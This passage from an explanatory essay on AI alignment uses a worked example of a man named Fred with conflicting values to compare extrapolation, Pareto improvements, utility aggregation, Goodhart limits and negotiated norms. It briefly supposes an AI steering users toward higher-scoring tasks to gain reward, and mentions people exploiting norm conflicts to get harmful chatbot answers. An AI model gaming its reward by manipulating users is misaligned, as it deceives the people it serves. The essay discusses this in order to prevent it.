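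But Fred's answers may be inconsistent over time. Suppose that each spring the AI simulates one course of reflection, which is equally likely to produce the sailor or the healer. If it gets the sailor the first spring and the healer the second, it starts the ship, then abandons it and starts the clinic. The chance that it will have finished neither after four summers is one in eight.

Even if the AI asked only once and then finished the project, both future Freds would prefer the harbour. Asking once gives the ship and the clinic equal chances, which is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3 to each Fred, while the harbour is worth 4. But the AI would never build the harbour, because each Fred ranks it second.

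The AI could avoid this by simulating both Freds and telling each about the other. They could then agree on the harbour. But the AI would have to know that there were two end points and decide how much say each should have.

One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* would assume even less about people. An AI could assume that a person can answer questions, without expecting them to answer the same question the same way each time. The commenter acknowledges that we would still need to say what it means for an AI to be aligned with that person.

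Arbital suggests helping the person with circular pizza preferences in some simpler way if what they ask for varies wildly with how we explain the problem to them. Likewise, if Fred's answers depend on which memoir he reads first, his AI could fall back on the harbour, though somebody would have to choose that fallback.

### Making only changes that all of Fred's values accept

The AI could also work with Fred's present values and make a change only if it is better by at least one of them and worse by none. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, and they usually apply the idea to groups of people. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to use it for AI on a large scale, and the same discussion considers applying it to one person's conflicting values.

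In Fred's case, the AI would only mend the boat. The ship is worse for caring, the clinic is worse for adventure, and his hatred of Steve rules out the harbour. The three approaches therefore lead to different results:

| What the AI does | If the timber would otherwise rot | If the shipwrights already have the timber |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only where both end points agree | Harbour | Ship |
| Asks one extrapolated Fred each spring | Ship or clinic, possibly after false starts | Ship or clinic, possibly after false starts |
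| Makes only changes that all his present values accept | Mended boat | Ship |

The mended boat is the least controversial result and also the least useful. If Fred had more values, the AI might not be able to do even that. With fifty values, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of ruling out a given change, only about one change in 200 would be compatible with all of them.

A commenter in the same discussion therefore suggests allowing changes that are slightly worse according to a few of a person's values. But the AI would have to decide which losses are small enough to ignore. The harbour scores −2 on Fred's hatred, and the ship scores −2 on his concern for others. If these scores are comparable, a rule based only on size can't ignore the first loss and count the second. The AI could ignore the hatred because Fred would lose it on reflection, but then it would be relying on extrapolation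 again.

The same commenter's more basic objection is that inconsistent values don't allow Pareto improvements at all. If one of Fred's values ranks project A above B, B above C, and C above A, the AI has no settled way to tell which changes make things worse by that value. The commenter concludes that we need a theory of which human inconsistencies an AI should respect and which it should ignore.

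One could also treat each value as a separate person and add up their utilities. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi lends this idea some support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the theorem applies to a group whose members have the same beliefs and obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If the AI also obeys the axioms and prefers whatever all the members prefer, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

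But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we weight Fred's three present values equally, the ship, the clinic and the harbour all score 3. Doubling the weight of caring puts the clinic first, doubling the weight of adventure puts the ship first, and halving the weight of hatred puts the harbour first. So the AI can get a complete ranking this way, but only by settling conflicts that Fred hasn't settled.

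### Staying where judgements are reliable

One could try to define Fred's utility function as that of an AI perfectly aligned with him. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, thinks this fails, because matter can take so many forms that there will always be possibilities the AI can't evaluate properly. At best, the AI would have a utility function for situations where its estimates of what is good are reliable. Nesov calls these situations its "Goodhart scope", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it.

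The limit matters because an AI that considers more strange plans has more chances to overrate one. Suppose it compares a familiar plan for a harbour, worth 5, with 10,000 strange plans that are really worth 0. If it overrates one strange plan in a thousand by 20, about ten will look much better than the harbour, and it will choose one of those. It would do better to consider only plans like those that Fred, or a slightly better-informed Fred, can judge well.

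The AI would need some way to tell when a plan is outside this range. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* suggests adapting a method from machine learning, where developers train a model on some of their data and check it on the rest. An AI could plan with part of the information that defines its goal and use the rest to check whether the plan exploits a loophole. If it does, the AI would want to shut down. The post's author thinks the scheme probably has fatal flaws. One difficulty is that the check can't catch a mistake present in both parts of the information.

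The AI would also miss any strange plans that are good, and might be unable to help when Fred needs it most. If a volcano destroyed the island, every plan for the survivors might be unfamiliar, and so might the result of doing nothing. The AI could gradually widen the range of plans it considers by helping Fred understand new situations, but it might not have time.

Nesov also thinks that people's preferences depend on their surroundings, not only on what is in their heads. If so, an AI couldn't extract Fred's values once and then pursue them on its own. It would always have to let its aims change with what happens to him, even after it had learned his values.

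### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles rather than aim to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They also find it far from clear how anyone could put a principle as abstract as CEV into practice.

A good assistant, on this account, would tell Fred what he needs to know about both careers without pretending to know which is better. It would let his values change but would not manipulate them. It might try to talk him out of harming Steve and might refuse to help him do it.

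Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train AI systems on norms, which the developers call preferences. When people rate a chatbot's answers as helpful or harmless, they apply a standard rather than report what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function may be good enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality.

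An AI that does many tasks could have a separate score for each, but adding the scores together would reward it for influencing which tasks people request. Suppose it gets 10 points for each grocery list and 2 for each harbour plan. It could then get more points by persuading a user who wants a harbour plan to ask for a grocery list instead.

To prevent this, the group suggests giving the AI preferential gaps. The AI would rank all the ways of planning a harbour but have no preference between histories in which Fred sets it different tasks. Such gaps are one of the obstacles to a utility function, but here they would serve as a safety feature. The group says it is unclear how to build them into AI systems at scale.

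Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of negotiated norms in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. In their view, an AI would ideally follow the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since it usually can't work that out, it should choose a less demanding method that suits the case, such as following an established rule or simulating a negotiation.

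One version of their theory uses a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining. For each possible agreement, the AI multiplies each person's gain in utility over having no agreement, and the best agreement is the one with the highest product. Suppose one way of sharing a boat is worth 5 to Ann and 5 to Bea, and another is worth 8 to Ann and 3 to Bea. If both would get 0 without an agreement, the products are 25 and 24, so the first is better. If Ann would instead get 3 without an agreement, the products are 2 × 5 = 10 and 5 × 3 = 15, so the second is better.

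The formula again depends on a default, and it needs a utility function for each person, which Fred may not have. It doesn't need a common scale, because doubling all of Ann's numbers doubles both products. But when the AI chooses between methods, it subtracts each method's cost from the expected product, so doubling Ann's numbers can change which method it picks. Levine and colleagues note that much of their account would still work with a different measure of how well things go, including one that doesn't put numbers on people's well-being.

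Norms can also conflict. Developers often train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest, but *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that this training only reinforces particular responses and doesn't teach the chatbots to weigh one norm against another. People can exploit conflicts between the norms to get harmful answers. An AI that followed norms on Fred's behalf would therefore need a way to settle such conflicts, much as Fred needs a way to settle conflicts between his values.

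*Position* (2026) objects to leaving the norms to negotiation, because the process may endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. It argues for a minimum standard that nobody can negotiate away, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of people's actual preferences. Such a standard could stop the AI from giving any weight to Fred's hatred of Steve, but it would have to come from somewhere other than Fred's preferences or an agreement.

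Developers have not generally adopted these proposals. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes training on preferences as the dominant technical approach. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes beyond role norms and proposes aligning institutions together with AI, using richer descriptions of what people value.

Role norms are also too narrow for CEV. They can guide an assistant whom Fred has asked to plan a harbour, but CEV also has to guide an AI that acts on its own, perhaps deciding what to do with a galaxy. Nobody has established roles or norms for such cases. People could try to agree on some, but if those are the norms they would accept with perfect information and unlimited time, the AI has to extrapolate people again, and what Fred would agree to may still depend on which memoir he reads first.
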